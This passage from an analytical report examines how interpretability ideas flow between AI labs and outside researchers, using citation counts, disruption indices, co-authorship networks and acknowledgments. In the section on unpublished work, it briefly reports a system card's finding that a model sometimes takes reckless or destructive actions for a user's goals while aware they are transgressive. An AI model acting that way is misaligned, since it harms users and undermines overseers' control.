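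Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects. Among the conference papers, whose tracks are known, 1,437 of 2,283 citations (63%) did. But interpretability papers were only about 7% of the papers with a known track and made the other 37% of these citations, so they cited their own subject more than five times as often as expected from their share of papers. That is normal for a research topic, and Mosbach and colleagues found that interpretability was roughly in the middle of the tracks in this respect.

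The results for the whole network depend on the classifier. It was right about 78% of the papers that survey respondents had named, and about 88% of 556 papers that two members of the team annotated by hand. Everything it labelled as interpretability was correct, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers among the 556. These figures fit together if it labelled 50 papers as interpretability and missed another 68. (The paper gives 506 as the number that were not about interpretability, but this appears to be the classifier's count, not the annotators'.)

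The classifier misses many interpretability papers, and this inflates the share of citations that come from other subjects. When a missed paper cites another interpretability paper, the citation counts as outside interest. Mosbach and colleagues argue that the missed papers make their results conservative, but that doesn't hold for this share. The 63% figure is safer because it doesn't rely on the classifier.

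The team then used Semantic Scholar's labels to see what the citations were for. Other papers cite the best-known interpretability work mostly as background, whereas they cite the best-known NLP papers on other subjects mostly for their methods. But Semantic Scholar also marks 456 papers classed as being about other subjects as highly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. About a third of these proposed new methods. This is decent evidence that interpretability findings lead people to build things, though up to 68 of the 456 may be interpretability papers that the classifier missed. Also, one of the team's examples is methods for reducing bias that cite datasets for detecting stereotypes. Those datasets fit the study's broad definition of interpretability, but they don't explain a model's internal computations.

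The study's most quoted conclusion is that highly influential work in NLP cites interpretability without being driven by it. Semantic Scholar marks 22 of the 50 most cited papers on other subjects (44%) as highly influenced by some interpretability work. A paper that cites several interpretability works is more likely to have at least one of those citations marked as influential. If each of the 50 papers cited five of them, and 11% of those citations were influential, about 44% of the papers would have at least one (1 − 0.89⁵). So the figure is about what ordinary citing would produce, and it doesn't show that interpretability had any special role in those papers.

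In the spring of 2024, Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of that group, 60% said interpretability research gave them ideas for their own research, compared with 91% of those who worked on it. Most respondents thought NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability research, but few thought progress would have been impossible. The people most involved in interpretability rated its contribution lower than the others did, so simple self-promotion probably doesn't explain the positive answers. But people who care about a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it, and 41% of the respondents were PhD students.

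These results group papers by subject, not by whether they came from a lab or from outside. A Google paper and a university paper count the same if both are in the interpretability track. The data and code are public, so someone could add each author's employer and count how often labs use methods from outside papers, and how often outsiders use methods from lab papers. That count would still miss much of the labs' work, because the 9,248 starting papers include nothing from the general machine-learning conferences, the forums or Anthropic's website. The survey partly makes up for this, because respondents could name any work that had influenced them. Of the 29 papers that more than one person named, five were about mechanistic interpretability.

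No follow-up seems to have compared labs with outsiders. The nearest is *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025), which estimates how much a topic affected later research by comparing papers on that topic with a control group from leading AI conferences. It found that deep learning had 3.1 times the effect of interpretability. The design is appealing because it is meant to estimate what would have happened without the topic, but it would be difficult to use for the effect of being written at a lab. Lab papers also differ from outside ones in computing power, audience and the models they study, so a control group would be hard to find.

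### Earlier work that nobody cites

Software that sorts references can't find one that was never made. Missing references are especially likely in interpretability because two communities came to study language models separately, as Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

NLP researchers were publishing analyses of what neural networks had learned about language by 2016, and in 2018 they started a workshop called BlackboxNLP. The mechanistic interpretability community began in computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant highlighting the pixels that affected a model's answer. Chris Olah has said he chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish his group's work from this kind of work. The group's approach was new in vision, but when the group turned to language models in 2021, others in that field already had similar aims and methods.

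Many of the people who followed came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they were worried about the risks of AI. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their work on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, in case the findings sped up the development of dangerous capabilities. Popular introductions to the field began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers had little reason to read earlier work, and many NLP researchers didn't know that the other community existed.

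Researchers can credit a method to the wrong paper, as happened with activation patching. In this technique, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide to the field attributed the technique to ROME, a paper from the same year on editing facts stored in a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Jesse Vig's group and Atticus Geiger's group had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Anyone who learned the technique from the guide would probably cite ROME. Because a university team wrote ROME, the mistake moved credit from some outside researchers to others, so it would not change a count of credit to labs versus outsiders.

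Different vocabulary can have the same effect. Since about 2012, machine-learning researchers had written about "entangled" representations, in which one unit mixes several unrelated factors. In 2020 Olah's group, then at OpenAI, called neurons that respond to several unrelated things "polysemantic", and used "superposition" for how a network might pack many features into few neurons. A 2016 study of words with several meanings had used almost the same terms. The OpenAI paper mentioned the older literature on entanglement only briefly, though a 2022 paper from Anthropic discussed it more fully. In this case, a lab group left outside predecessors uncited.

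Critics within the AI safety community argue that safety researchers tend to rename and repeat what others have done because they work in a few places, know one another personally and often advise newcomers to start a project instead of reading. NLP researchers complained publicly. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents.

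Some of the newcomers reply that they looked at academic interpretability and found little they could use. They say much of it judged explanations by whether people found them helpful, which doesn't show whether an explanation matches what the model computes. Other studies, they say, looked for structures linguists had already named, such as syntax trees, and paid less attention to what the model was doing. Some of these newcomers also admit that they haven't read widely and may be prejudiced. Others object to the word "reinvented" and think restating an old idea in a new framework can be valuable.

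The reply is a fair explanation of why the newcomers ignored work on, say, user ratings of explanations. It is a much weaker one for activation patching, which they found useful enough to make a standard tool.

If a paper doesn't cite similar earlier work that its authors knew about, the citation record misses real influence. If they didn't know about it, the earlier work had no direct influence on them, and the record is wrong only about who came first. Independent rediscovery is common enough, as with sparse autoencoders in 2023, that similarity alone can't show whether they knew.

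Two groups may come up with the same method independently, but they are unlikely to choose the same test sentences or arbitrary settings, so shared details like these are better evidence that one group used the other's work. Comparing versions of a preprint also helps. If the first version doesn't cite an earlier paper and the second does, someone probably pointed out the omission after the first was posted. The added citation then acknowledges that the other paper came first, and a study of influence should leave it out.

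"Outside researchers" is also too broad a category, because it includes both university NLP researchers and unaffiliated forum writers despite the split between the two communities. If Anthropic's outside references went mostly to people from the mechanistic community, the totals could make the lab look open to outside ideas even if most university research had no effect on it. A study should therefore also sort outside papers by community, as Saphra and Wiegreffe do by looking at how the lead authors entered the field.

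*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) surveys 181 works on getting insights out of tables, whose authors describe similar problems under different names. It gives each work the label its authors chose, maps the citations among the works and measures whether they tend to stay within a label. A similar study of interpretability could take papers on one problem, such as finding which components a model uses for a task, and check whether those their authors call mechanistic cite the others.

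The number of citation links the survey found also depended heavily on the source. Extracting references from the PDFs gave 959 links between the works, and the databases added another 40. Semantic Scholar alone had 809 and OpenAlex only 109. With OpenAlex's data, almost any two communities would seem unaware of each other.

### Attention and disruption

A paper can collect many citations without changing what people cite afterwards. The disruption index is meant to measure that change. It uses three counts of later papers: those that cite the paper but none of its references (a), those that cite the paper and at least one of its references (b), and those that cite at least one of its references but not the paper (c). The index is (a − b) / (a + b + c), which ranges from −1 to 1.

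Suppose that in a few years 50 papers cite the Jacobian lens without any of its sources, 30 cite it alongside the logit lens or another source, and 120 cite only the sources. The index is (50 − 30) / 200 = 0.1, which suggests that the new lens has begun to replace the old ones. If the 50 and 30 were swapped, the index would be −0.1, which would mean that the paper had consolidated the earlier work and people still thought of the new and old work together.

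Chow and Poon used the index to compare university and company research in *Visibility Is Not Disruption* (2026), their final-year undergraduate project at the University of Hong Kong. They examined citations in the first five years of 399,881 articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021 that OpenAlex labels as AI. They ranked papers within each year and estimated each group's chance of reaching the top tenth, after statistical adjustment.

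| Authors | Top tenth for citations | Top tenth for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Academic and industry | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Industry only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

Industry papers were about twice as likely as academic ones to be among the most cited, and academic papers were about 1.3 times as likely to be among the most disruptive. Chow and Poon conclude that attracting attention is separate from redirecting research. They add that the index doesn't measure quality or novelty, and that the results show association, not cause.

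*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* reports the opposite for disruption. Among AI conference papers up to 2020, industry papers had an average disruption index 42% higher than academic papers. The printed p-value is below 0.001, but the test statistic given, 2.75, corresponds to about 0.006, so the result is less certain than reported. The two studies also use different measures. A few extreme papers can raise an average, but how extreme they are does not affect a top-tenth ranking. Conference papers are also a narrower group than everything OpenAlex labels as AI. The conference study did find that academic papers were more novel, meaning they cited more unusual combinations of work.

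*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research that uses the index, includes a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues that follows 143,000 AI researchers. After moving from universities to companies, they produced work that was less cited, less disruptive and less novel the longer they stayed. This fits Chow and Poon's result on disruption. The decline may be partly an effect of timing, since companies tend to hire people just after their best work, and most people's later work would look less impressive wherever they were employed.

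Leaving out references makes a paper look disruptive on this index, a weakness that matters a lot in interpretability. If a paper has no recorded references, nobody can cite it together with them, so b and c are both zero and the index is 1 as soon as anyone cites the paper. A paper that reinvents a method without citing the earlier versions gets a similar, smaller boost. References missing from a database have the same effect, and Borrego and Urbano found that most OpenAlex records list none. Chow and Poon don't say in their post whether they excluded such papers. If incomplete records are more common for small university journals than for the big conferences where companies publish, that could explain some of the academic advantage.

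The index also uses a five-year window, so nobody can score the 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders until 2028, or the Jacobian lens until 2031. It treats all later papers alike, whether labs or outsiders wrote them.

A simpler measure would avoid some of these problems: the share of outside papers citing the Jacobian lens each quarter that also cite the logit lens. If that share fell steadily, outsiders would be coming to treat the idea as Anthropic's. The same measure for lab papers would show whether lab researchers were forgetting the source faster than outsiders were.

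## Reading co-authorship and acknowledgments

Author lists and acknowledgments are both evidence of contact, but co-authorship doesn't show who influenced whom. If three people at Google DeepMind and two at MIT write a paper together, the byline looks the same whichever side had the idea. Acknowledgments do show who helped whom, but authors choose whom to thank.

### Building a network from author lists

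In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a line joins any two people who have written a paper together. A paper with n authors adds n(n − 1)/2 lines, so a two-author paper adds 1 and the *Open Problems* review, which has 29 authors, adds 406. Two people who wrote a paper with no other co-authors probably know each other better than two of those 29, so most studies give the lines different weights.

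Researchers usually weight co-authorship ties with a formula from the physicist Mark Newman. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, he analysed papers from 1995 to 1999 in physics, biomedicine and computer science. He gave each pair of authors on a paper a weight of 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of authors, as if each author divided their time equally among their co-authors. He then added up the weights from all the pair's shared papers. Two people who wrote three papers together, with four, two and three authors, have a tie of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6. An author's ties from any one co-authored paper add up to 1, however long the author list is. NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, includes this formula under Newman's name in *collaboration_weighted_projected_graph*.

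Centrality measures how important a point's position in the network is. Betweenness, which Mosbach and colleagues calculated for papers, can be calculated the same way for people, and Newman treats it as a sign of who controls the flow of information. Eigenvector centrality gives a point a high score if its neighbours have high scores. Suppose universities A, B and C have all written papers with one another, and a lab has written only with A. If A's score is 1, B and C each score 0.85 and the lab scores 0.46. Fifty more papers written only by the lab's own staff would not change its score.

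A highly influential lab can have low centrality in the co-authorship network. If it publishes without outside co-authors and many other researchers copy its methods, its influence will show up in citations instead.

### The study of 200 papers

For *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science PhD students built networks from 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers but ranked much lower on eigenvector centrality, where elite universities dominated. The students call the labs "surprisingly insular". Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. The students concluded that a small group of people with several affiliations, many of whom had moved between universities and companies in mid-career, held this network together.

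They call their edge weight Newman's, but they used 1/√(n − 1) instead of 1/(n − 1). The square root makes a large difference on long author lists:

| Authors on the paper | Weight of each tie, with the square root | One author's total | Weight of each tie, Newman | One author's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 0.05 | 1 |

The students wanted to stop papers with many authors from dominating the network. The square root helps, since the two totals would be 4 and 19 without any weights, but an author still gains more than twice as much from the paper with more authors. Newman's weight removes this advantage.

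The choice of weights can also change who appears to be a bridge. Newman defines the distance between two people as the inverse of the strength of their tie. Suppose two researchers share a 20-author paper and are also linked through two other people by a chain of three 5-author papers. With Newman's weights, the direct route has a length of 19 and the chain has a length of 12, so the shortest route goes through the two intermediaries. With the square root, the lengths are 4.4 and 6, so the direct route is shorter and the intermediaries get no credit for connecting the pair. The students don't state whether their betweenness scores used the weights. If the scores did use them, switching to Newman's formula would probably raise the scores of people who work in small teams.

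The students used a different formula for institutions, so this problem doesn't explain why labs rank low. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, the tie is ln(1 + *ab*). Five authors from each give a tie of 3.3, and nine from one and one from the other give 2.3. The formula doesn't correct for the number of institutions on a paper. The *Open Problems* review would create 171 ties among its 19 institutions, as many as 171 papers by two institutions each. A few very broad collaborations could decide much of the ranking, and papers written entirely by one lab's staff add no ties.

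The students also report an assortativity of 0.087 for the institutions. Assortativity runs from −1 to 1 and is high when institutions mostly write with others of their own kind, so a score near zero suggests that they choose partners almost without regard to sector. The labs are insular mainly in that they write many papers alone. The score provides little evidence that they avoid universities when they do collaborate.

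### Whether a few people hold it together

According to the students, authors with several affiliations make up less than 10% of the population but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Taken literally, this is impossible, because 10% of the 1,815 authors is about 181 people, while 60% of the top quarter (about 454 people) would be 272.

The likely explanation is that most authors have a betweenness of zero. Someone with a single paper can't be a bridge, because that paper links all their co-authors to one another. If more than three-quarters of the authors have one paper, the 75th percentile is zero, and the group above it is everyone with a positive score. If 60% of that group is 181 people or fewer, the whole group is at most about 300.

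This makes the finding much less striking. The students counted affiliations across all of a person's papers, so people with one paper rarely have more than one affiliation. If all 181 people with several affiliations were among those 300, they would make up 60% of the group simply because they had written more papers. The students say the pattern holds at any threshold, but a higher threshold selects people with even more papers. A fairer test would compare the betweenness of people who had changed employers with that of people who had written the same number of papers but had not changed employers.

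Merging people who share a name can exaggerate the same pattern. Newman found that one "T. Suzuki" had apparently published 1,697 biomedical papers in five years, almost certainly because the database had merged several people. Two researchers with the same name, one at a university and one at a lab, would look like one person connecting the two institutions. With 1,815 authors, checking every bridging author by hand would be feasible.

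In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) make a similar claim about bridges between two neighbouring fields. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and limited their author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields.

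They randomly reassigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" while keeping the network the same, and the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths between the two groups. So most of the concentration comes from the shape of the co-authorship network, and only about 5 percentage points come from the divide between safety and ethics. Newman found something similar in physics, where about 70% of the shortest paths leading to him passed through two of his collaborators.

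Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors to show how fragile the links were. The share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero after they removed 100 people, as expected for a group that started with about 46. The share fell to zero in their randomised networks too, so their table doesn't support their claim that the decline was far faster in the real network. After they removed 200 authors, the top 5% carried 50.8% of the paths in the real network, compared with 47.5% when they shuffled the labels and 18.3% when they rewired the ties.

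Their evidence of separation is better. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The 83.1% figure is also well above chance. If the 1,233 authors who wrote only about safety and the 1,003 who wrote only about ethics had mixed at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field.

However, about half the people in the network had written on both subjects, and it isn't clear how Roytburg and Miller counted them. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with their own side. These figures fit the overall 83.1% only if every collaboration counted was safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either assigned people who worked on both to one side or left them out, and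 leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two sides.

Repeating this for labs and outside researchers would require care with the baseline. If lab staff were 10% of authors and everyone chose co-authors at random, 82% of collaborations would stay within one group (0.9² + 0.1²), mostly because outsiders would write with other outsiders. A result of 83% would look like strong separation but be barely above chance. A better measure is how often lab authors write with outsiders, compared with how often they would by chance.

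### How the 200 papers were chosen

The students started from landmark papers and added others from social media, forums and searches for prominent researchers. They then checked the list against four expert reading lists, because they wanted the papers practitioners regard as the canon. This method favours authors who were already well known, and well-known people tend to be well connected.

Co-authorship with a lab may affect whether a paper gets onto such a list. In the comments on the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, an earlier catalogue of AI safety work, one reader compared two papers on making image classifiers robust. The catalogue included *AugMix* but not *Common Corruptions*, which had four times as many citations. The reader wrote that the main difference was *AugMix*'s co-authors from DeepMind. This is one anecdote, and the reader admitted to a bias in favour of the omitted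 researchers. If it is typical, though, part of the labs' prominence comes from how people compile the lists.

Readers made similar objections to the 200-paper corpus. One pointed out that the MATS fellowship programme alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding those listed by similar programmes would bring the total to between 400 and 500. Anna Thieser, one of the students, replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated". The students also said they had avoided keyword searches for fear of distorting the results in a fragmented field, and that they planned to test a larger corpus eventually.

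A wider corpus changes the ranking. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory found that Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most AI safety articles. Among highly cited articles, Carnegie Mellon came first.

Fellowships cause a problem that a larger corpus won't solve. If a PhD student at Oxford joins MATS, writes a paper with a mentor at Google DeepMind and lists only Oxford as an affiliation, the network shows a tie between Oxford and Google DeepMind but leaves out MATS, which arranged the collaboration. The students acknowledged that this might explain some of the universities' apparent centrality, and said they would check how many authors with several affiliations were mentors or fellows.

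Fellowships can also help show whether a lab influenced a fellow or the fellow influenced the lab. A study could record what each fellow worked on before the programme, what the joint paper was about and what the fellow did next. If someone who had never worked on sparse autoencoders wrote about them with an Anthropic mentor and kept working on them afterwards without the mentor, Anthropic probably influenced that person. The study should also record mentors' work before and after the programme, because the lab's next paper may use an idea that a fellow brought. Fellows often apply to mentors whose subjects they already like, so sharing a mentor's interests after the programme is weak evidence of influence unless the fellow's interests changed.

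### The conference survey

The 2026 survey of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, used a much broader corpus of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026. This total excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of the papers (4.2%) as AI safety papers and assigned 657 of these to interpretability, the largest of 17 safety topics.

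Google DeepMind appeared on 107 safety papers and led 42 of them, so others led about 60%. OpenAI appeared on 74 and Anthropic on 51. MATS led 48, the most of any organisation the survey tracked.

To find these connections, a program searched the first page and acknowledgments of each paper for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or just a mention. About 600 papers had a confirmed connection. The survey team estimates that this method missed around 10% of affiliations, and warns that it could overlook a credit to a mentor deep in an appendix. If the missed affiliations were spread evenly, Google DeepMind's true total would be about 119.

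Another gap in the search matters more for influence. It looked for the names of organisations, so a sentence thanking Neel Nanda for his advice would probably not count as a connection to Google DeepMind unless it also named his employer. Finding such links requires listing lab researchers with their dates of employment and searching the acknowledgments for their names. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Acknowledgement Texts in Web of Science*, discussed below, searched for people as well as funders, so this is feasible.

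Among funders, the acknowledgments credited the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund on 10 and the Future of Life Institute on 8. If one foundation pays several university groups to study a subject that labs also study, the groups' papers will resemble the labs' papers even if neither influenced the other. A study of influence should therefore compare outside papers with the same funder, some by authors who had contact with a lab and some by authors who had none.

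Most of the safety papers had no connection to any organisation on the list. In 2019, 5 of 9 papers had a connection, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026, so most of the growth came from people outside the tracked groups. These people may still follow the labs closely, but only their citations would show it.

The survey team released its code, the topic assigned to each paper and the organisations it found, so someone could select the 657 interpretability papers and count how many each lab led or co-wrote. If each lab's share of these papers matched its share of safety papers overall, Google DeepMind would appear on about 30, OpenAI on 21 and Anthropic on 14. A real count might differ a lot from these estimates, and 14 papers over eight years would be too few to show a reliable trend.

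The 657 papers also do not include every interpretability paper at these conferences. The language model first sorted all the papers into four classes, and a class separate from safety combines truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI. A university paper that explains a model's predictions without mentioning safety may be in that class. The search for organisations covered only the safety papers, so a broader study would have to run it again. The 657 would still be a useful starting list for the citation counts described above, once someone had added papers from forums and lab websites.

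### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The 200-paper study describes labs as insular, while the conference survey shows Google DeepMind on dozens of papers that others led. Labs do well in both studies on the simplest measure, which counts every paper with at least one lab author. The studies differ on how often labs work with others, but much of that difference could come from which papers each study included.

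Suppose a lab writes 100 safety papers, 60 with only its own staff and 40 with outsiders. It puts most of the in-house papers on its website and sends the joint ones to conferences, partly because students need conference publications. Someone surveying conference papers might find the 40 joint papers and conclude that the lab always collaborates. A list of the lab's 30 best-known papers might include 25 in-house and 5 joint, which would make the lab look closed. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic does publish much of its interpretability research on its own site, which a conference survey would miss.

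The studies also credit the same paper differently. If the Oxford student's paper acknowledged MATS, it would probably count as led by MATS in the conference survey. In the 200-paper network, it would count as a link between Oxford and Google DeepMind.

The two studies also measure different things. The survey counts papers, while eigenvector centrality depends on who a lab's partners are. A lab that wrote 65 papers with small groups that rarely collaborated with anyone else could still have a low score. Calculating both measures on one corpus that includes lab websites, fellowship papers and conference papers would best settle the matter. Until someone does, the survey is better evidence that lab researchers take part in outside work, and the 200-paper study is better evidence that the labs wrote many of their best-known papers in-house.

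Institutional networks also leave out job changes. Hoagy Cunningham's move from EleutherAI to Anthropic would not create a tie between the two unless their staff wrote a paper together. A network of individuals would show the connection, since Cunningham would have co-authors from both places. Because interpretability researchers change jobs often, a network of individuals is more useful for this field.

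### What people thank one another for

Acknowledgments mix several kinds of help. Katherine McCain, whose 1991 classification is summarised in *Embedding Models for Supervised Automatic Extraction and Classification of Named Entities* (2023), separated the sharing of research information, specific discussions of the research, general conversation with peers, and technical or clerical support. She also had a category for indirect access to research information. In interpretability, it makes sense to separate the kinds of help by how much they could have changed the work:

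| Reason for thanks | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a finished draft | Contact late in the project, with probably a small effect on the experiments | Whether a later version of the paper changed |
| Discussion before or during the work | A possible effect on the question or method | What the person thanked was working on at the time |
| Mentoring | A large effect on the choice of question | The mentor's employer at the time |
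| Computing or access to a model | The work might have been impossible without it | Whether the offer limited the subject |
| Funding | A possible effect on the subject | Whether the funder had asked for work on it |

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* reports that each MATS fellow receives "12k in compute", presumably dollars. A paper may mention this only as support from MATS, though the amount could limit how large a model the fellow can study.

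*Making visible the invisible through the analysis of acknowledgements in the humanities* (Díaz-Faes and Bordons, 2017) argues that thanking peers for discussion records an intellectual debt, as a citation does. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Acknowledgement Texts in Web of Science* (2022) cites an earlier proposal by Giles and Councill to use such thanks as a measure of a person's contribution to science. The argument is stronger for the humanities, where most papers have one author, so anyone else who helped can appear only in the acknowledgments. The 200 safety papers averaged at least nine authors each, so someone who helped a good deal could have become an author instead.

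Saphra and Wiegreffe thanked Nanda and Olah for feedback on *Mechanistic?*, a paper about the community that Nanda and Olah had helped to build. Their feedback may therefore have corrected the history more than it changed the argument. A coder should record two contacts from labs to outsiders and leave the size of their effect on the paper blank.

The 2026 conference survey thanks everyone who gave feedback but doesn't name them, so people at labs may have shaped the whole classification or never seen it. The only help that can be traced is funding from BlueDot Rapid Grants.

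The commentary by Dehaene and Naccache, whose questions led to some of the changes in Anthropic's global-workspace paper, is much more informative than a co-author list or an acknowledgment. An ordinary acknowledgment would have recorded their influence only as a line of thanks. But Anthropic published the commentary itself and presumably chose whom to ask, so other critics whose questions led to changes might have had no chance to say so in print.

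When a lab publishes an outside team's replication of its result alongside its own paper, the replication mostly shows that outsiders have taken up the lab's method. It is also evidence that the outside team influenced the lab if the lab changed a claim or fixed an error because of it. Comparing the draft the outside team received with the published paper would show whether this happened, but drafts are rarely public.

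### From thanks to influence

To test whether personal contact helped new ideas spread, Doehne and Herfeld (also summarised in *Embedding Models for Supervised Automatic Extraction and Classification of Named Entities*) read the acknowledgments of papers associated with the Cowles Foundation, an economics research institute, from the early 1940s to 1970. They found that the institute's social structure and scientific leaders partly influenced who adopted innovations early.

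The same design would suit sparse autoencoders. A researcher could list the outside groups that published on the technique in the year after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, then check whether their earlier papers thanked Anthropic staff or had them as co-authors. The comparison group would be outsiders who worked on similar subjects but did not take up the technique. If the early adopters had much more contact beforehand, conversation probably helped the idea spread. If they had no more contact than the others, the paper alone was probably enough. People already interested in the idea may also have sought out Anthropic staff, so the study should check whether contact came before or after a group's first work on related methods.

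### Courtesy and missing thanks

Authors may thank people out of politeness, such as everyone who attended a talk, or to make the paper look better, such as a famous researcher who replied to one email. Specific thanks like "for suggesting the experiment in section 4" are more credible evidence of influence than "for helpful discussions", which could describe almost anything. If a group uses the same list of names in several papers, a coder should count it once unless the wording shows separate help.

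Acknowledgments can also be missing for innocent reasons. Conference submissions are usually anonymous during review, and authors leave out thanks that would identify them, so a study that uses submitted versions will find far fewer acknowledgments than one that uses final versions. Help given in a public chat room or in a reply to a bug report may go unacknowledged because the person who received it didn't write the acknowledgments.

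Acknowledgments may omit help from outsiders more often than help from lab staff, because outsiders who want jobs, mentors or attention from labs have more reason to thank lab staff than lab staff have to thank them. Suppose lab staff and outsiders each help with the other's projects 100 times, and outsiders thank their helpers 80% of the time while lab staff do so 50% of the time. The acknowledgments would show 80 cases of lab influence and 50 of outside influence, even though the true numbers were equal.

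To estimate how often papers leave out people who helped, a researcher could ask 50 people at labs and 50 outside them which projects they advised on in the past year, then check whether the resulting papers thanked them. Helpers may overrate their advice, so each should describe what they suggested, and the authors should confirm whether they used it. This would show how often each group fails to thank the other, and how much advice the authors had forgotten.

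## Allowing for work the labs do not publish

Reference lists, bylines and acknowledgments are available only for released documents. Labs also do interpretability research that they never release, release late, or mention only in a sentence of a longer document. Outsiders don't know how much of this research there is, so they can't simply correct for it, but they can work out how much the missing work could change a result and look for other evidence of where the ideas in that work came from.

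### What the record leaves out

Some results stay out of the literature because nobody thinks they deserve a paper. Anthropic's interpretability team says in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that it is posting some minor points because it will probably never write a paper about them, and it asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The team presumably drops other results without posting them.

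Labs also build tools that only they can use. *White-Box Interpretability* is an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's abilities and risks released with it. The summary describes one such tool, the "activation verbalizer", an earlier version of the same model that Anthropic trained to read an internal state and summarise it in plain language. The verbalizer can make things up, so Anthropic gives weight to a concept that keeps coming up at different points in the text. Outsiders who want to try the idea have to rebuild the tool on an open model.

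Other findings appear only in system cards. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. A corpus made up only of papers would not contain this claim. For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states) as "practical tools". Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their data, which makes sense for a count of research papers but excludes the documents in which labs are most likely to describe using interpretability on a product.

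A footnote in *Circuits Updates* describes internal work that helped to motivate a public paper but that a citation count would miss. A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of feature activations for a single transcript, far too many to read. For the Opus 4.6 card, the team compared contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant features, but still found the work unwieldy. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme then tried training an autoencoder on Qwen's internal states, averaged over each turn of a conversation. A judge model preferred the new features 77% of the time as a description of a whole turn, but it could use them to pick the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, against 95% for ordinary features. The fellows' paper is public, but the team's difficulty with the earlier method appears mainly in that footnote.

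### How missing work hides influence

Suppose an engineer at a lab runs the logit lens on every new version of a model to find where its answers go wrong. If the lab never writes this up, nostalgebraist, who introduced the method, gets no citation, however useful it is. The more routine an outside method becomes inside a lab, the less likely anyone is to publish a paper about using it.

Labs' influence on outside researchers can also go unrecorded. After hearing in a talk that a lab tried a method for six months and gave up, a PhD student may choose a different project. Neither the lab's failed project nor the student's abandoned one produces a paper. Mentors and new colleagues pass on the same kind of knowledge. Someone who has left a lab may not be free to say where an idea came from.

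Late publication can reverse the apparent direction of influence. Suppose a lab finds something in January and holds the paper until July. An outsider hears about it in February and publishes a version in April. If the lab's July paper cites the April one, the outsider appears to have influenced the lab, when the opposite happened. Such delays are also longer than the monthly or quarterly periods that suit a shuffled-citation test, so a study should treat an outsider's lead of less than six months over a lab as uncertain unless there is other evidence of the dates.

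### How much labs hold back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former scientists at the lab told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management sometimes held papers for up to six months and blocked others altogether. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* gives two examples of work the lab held back: research in which Google's own models did poorly, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's.

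All three outlets repeated the same newspaper story, so they don't confirm one another. The restrictions they describe apply to work that could help competitors or embarrass the company, and much interpretability research does neither. A paper showing that Gemini hides its reasoning might be restricted, though.

Strauss and colleagues found "some evidence" that the labs and universities they tracked published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the lab may be holding papers back, citing the Financial Times, and that it has also moved from pure research towards building Gemini. But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also showed notable declines. Universities have little reason to keep papers secret, and it would be surprising if they had written less about such a fast-growing subject.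 OpenAlex may not have added all the 2024 papers by the time the team downloaded its data. If so, that also explains part of Google DeepMind's fall, and the fairer figure is how much further its output fell than the universities' did.

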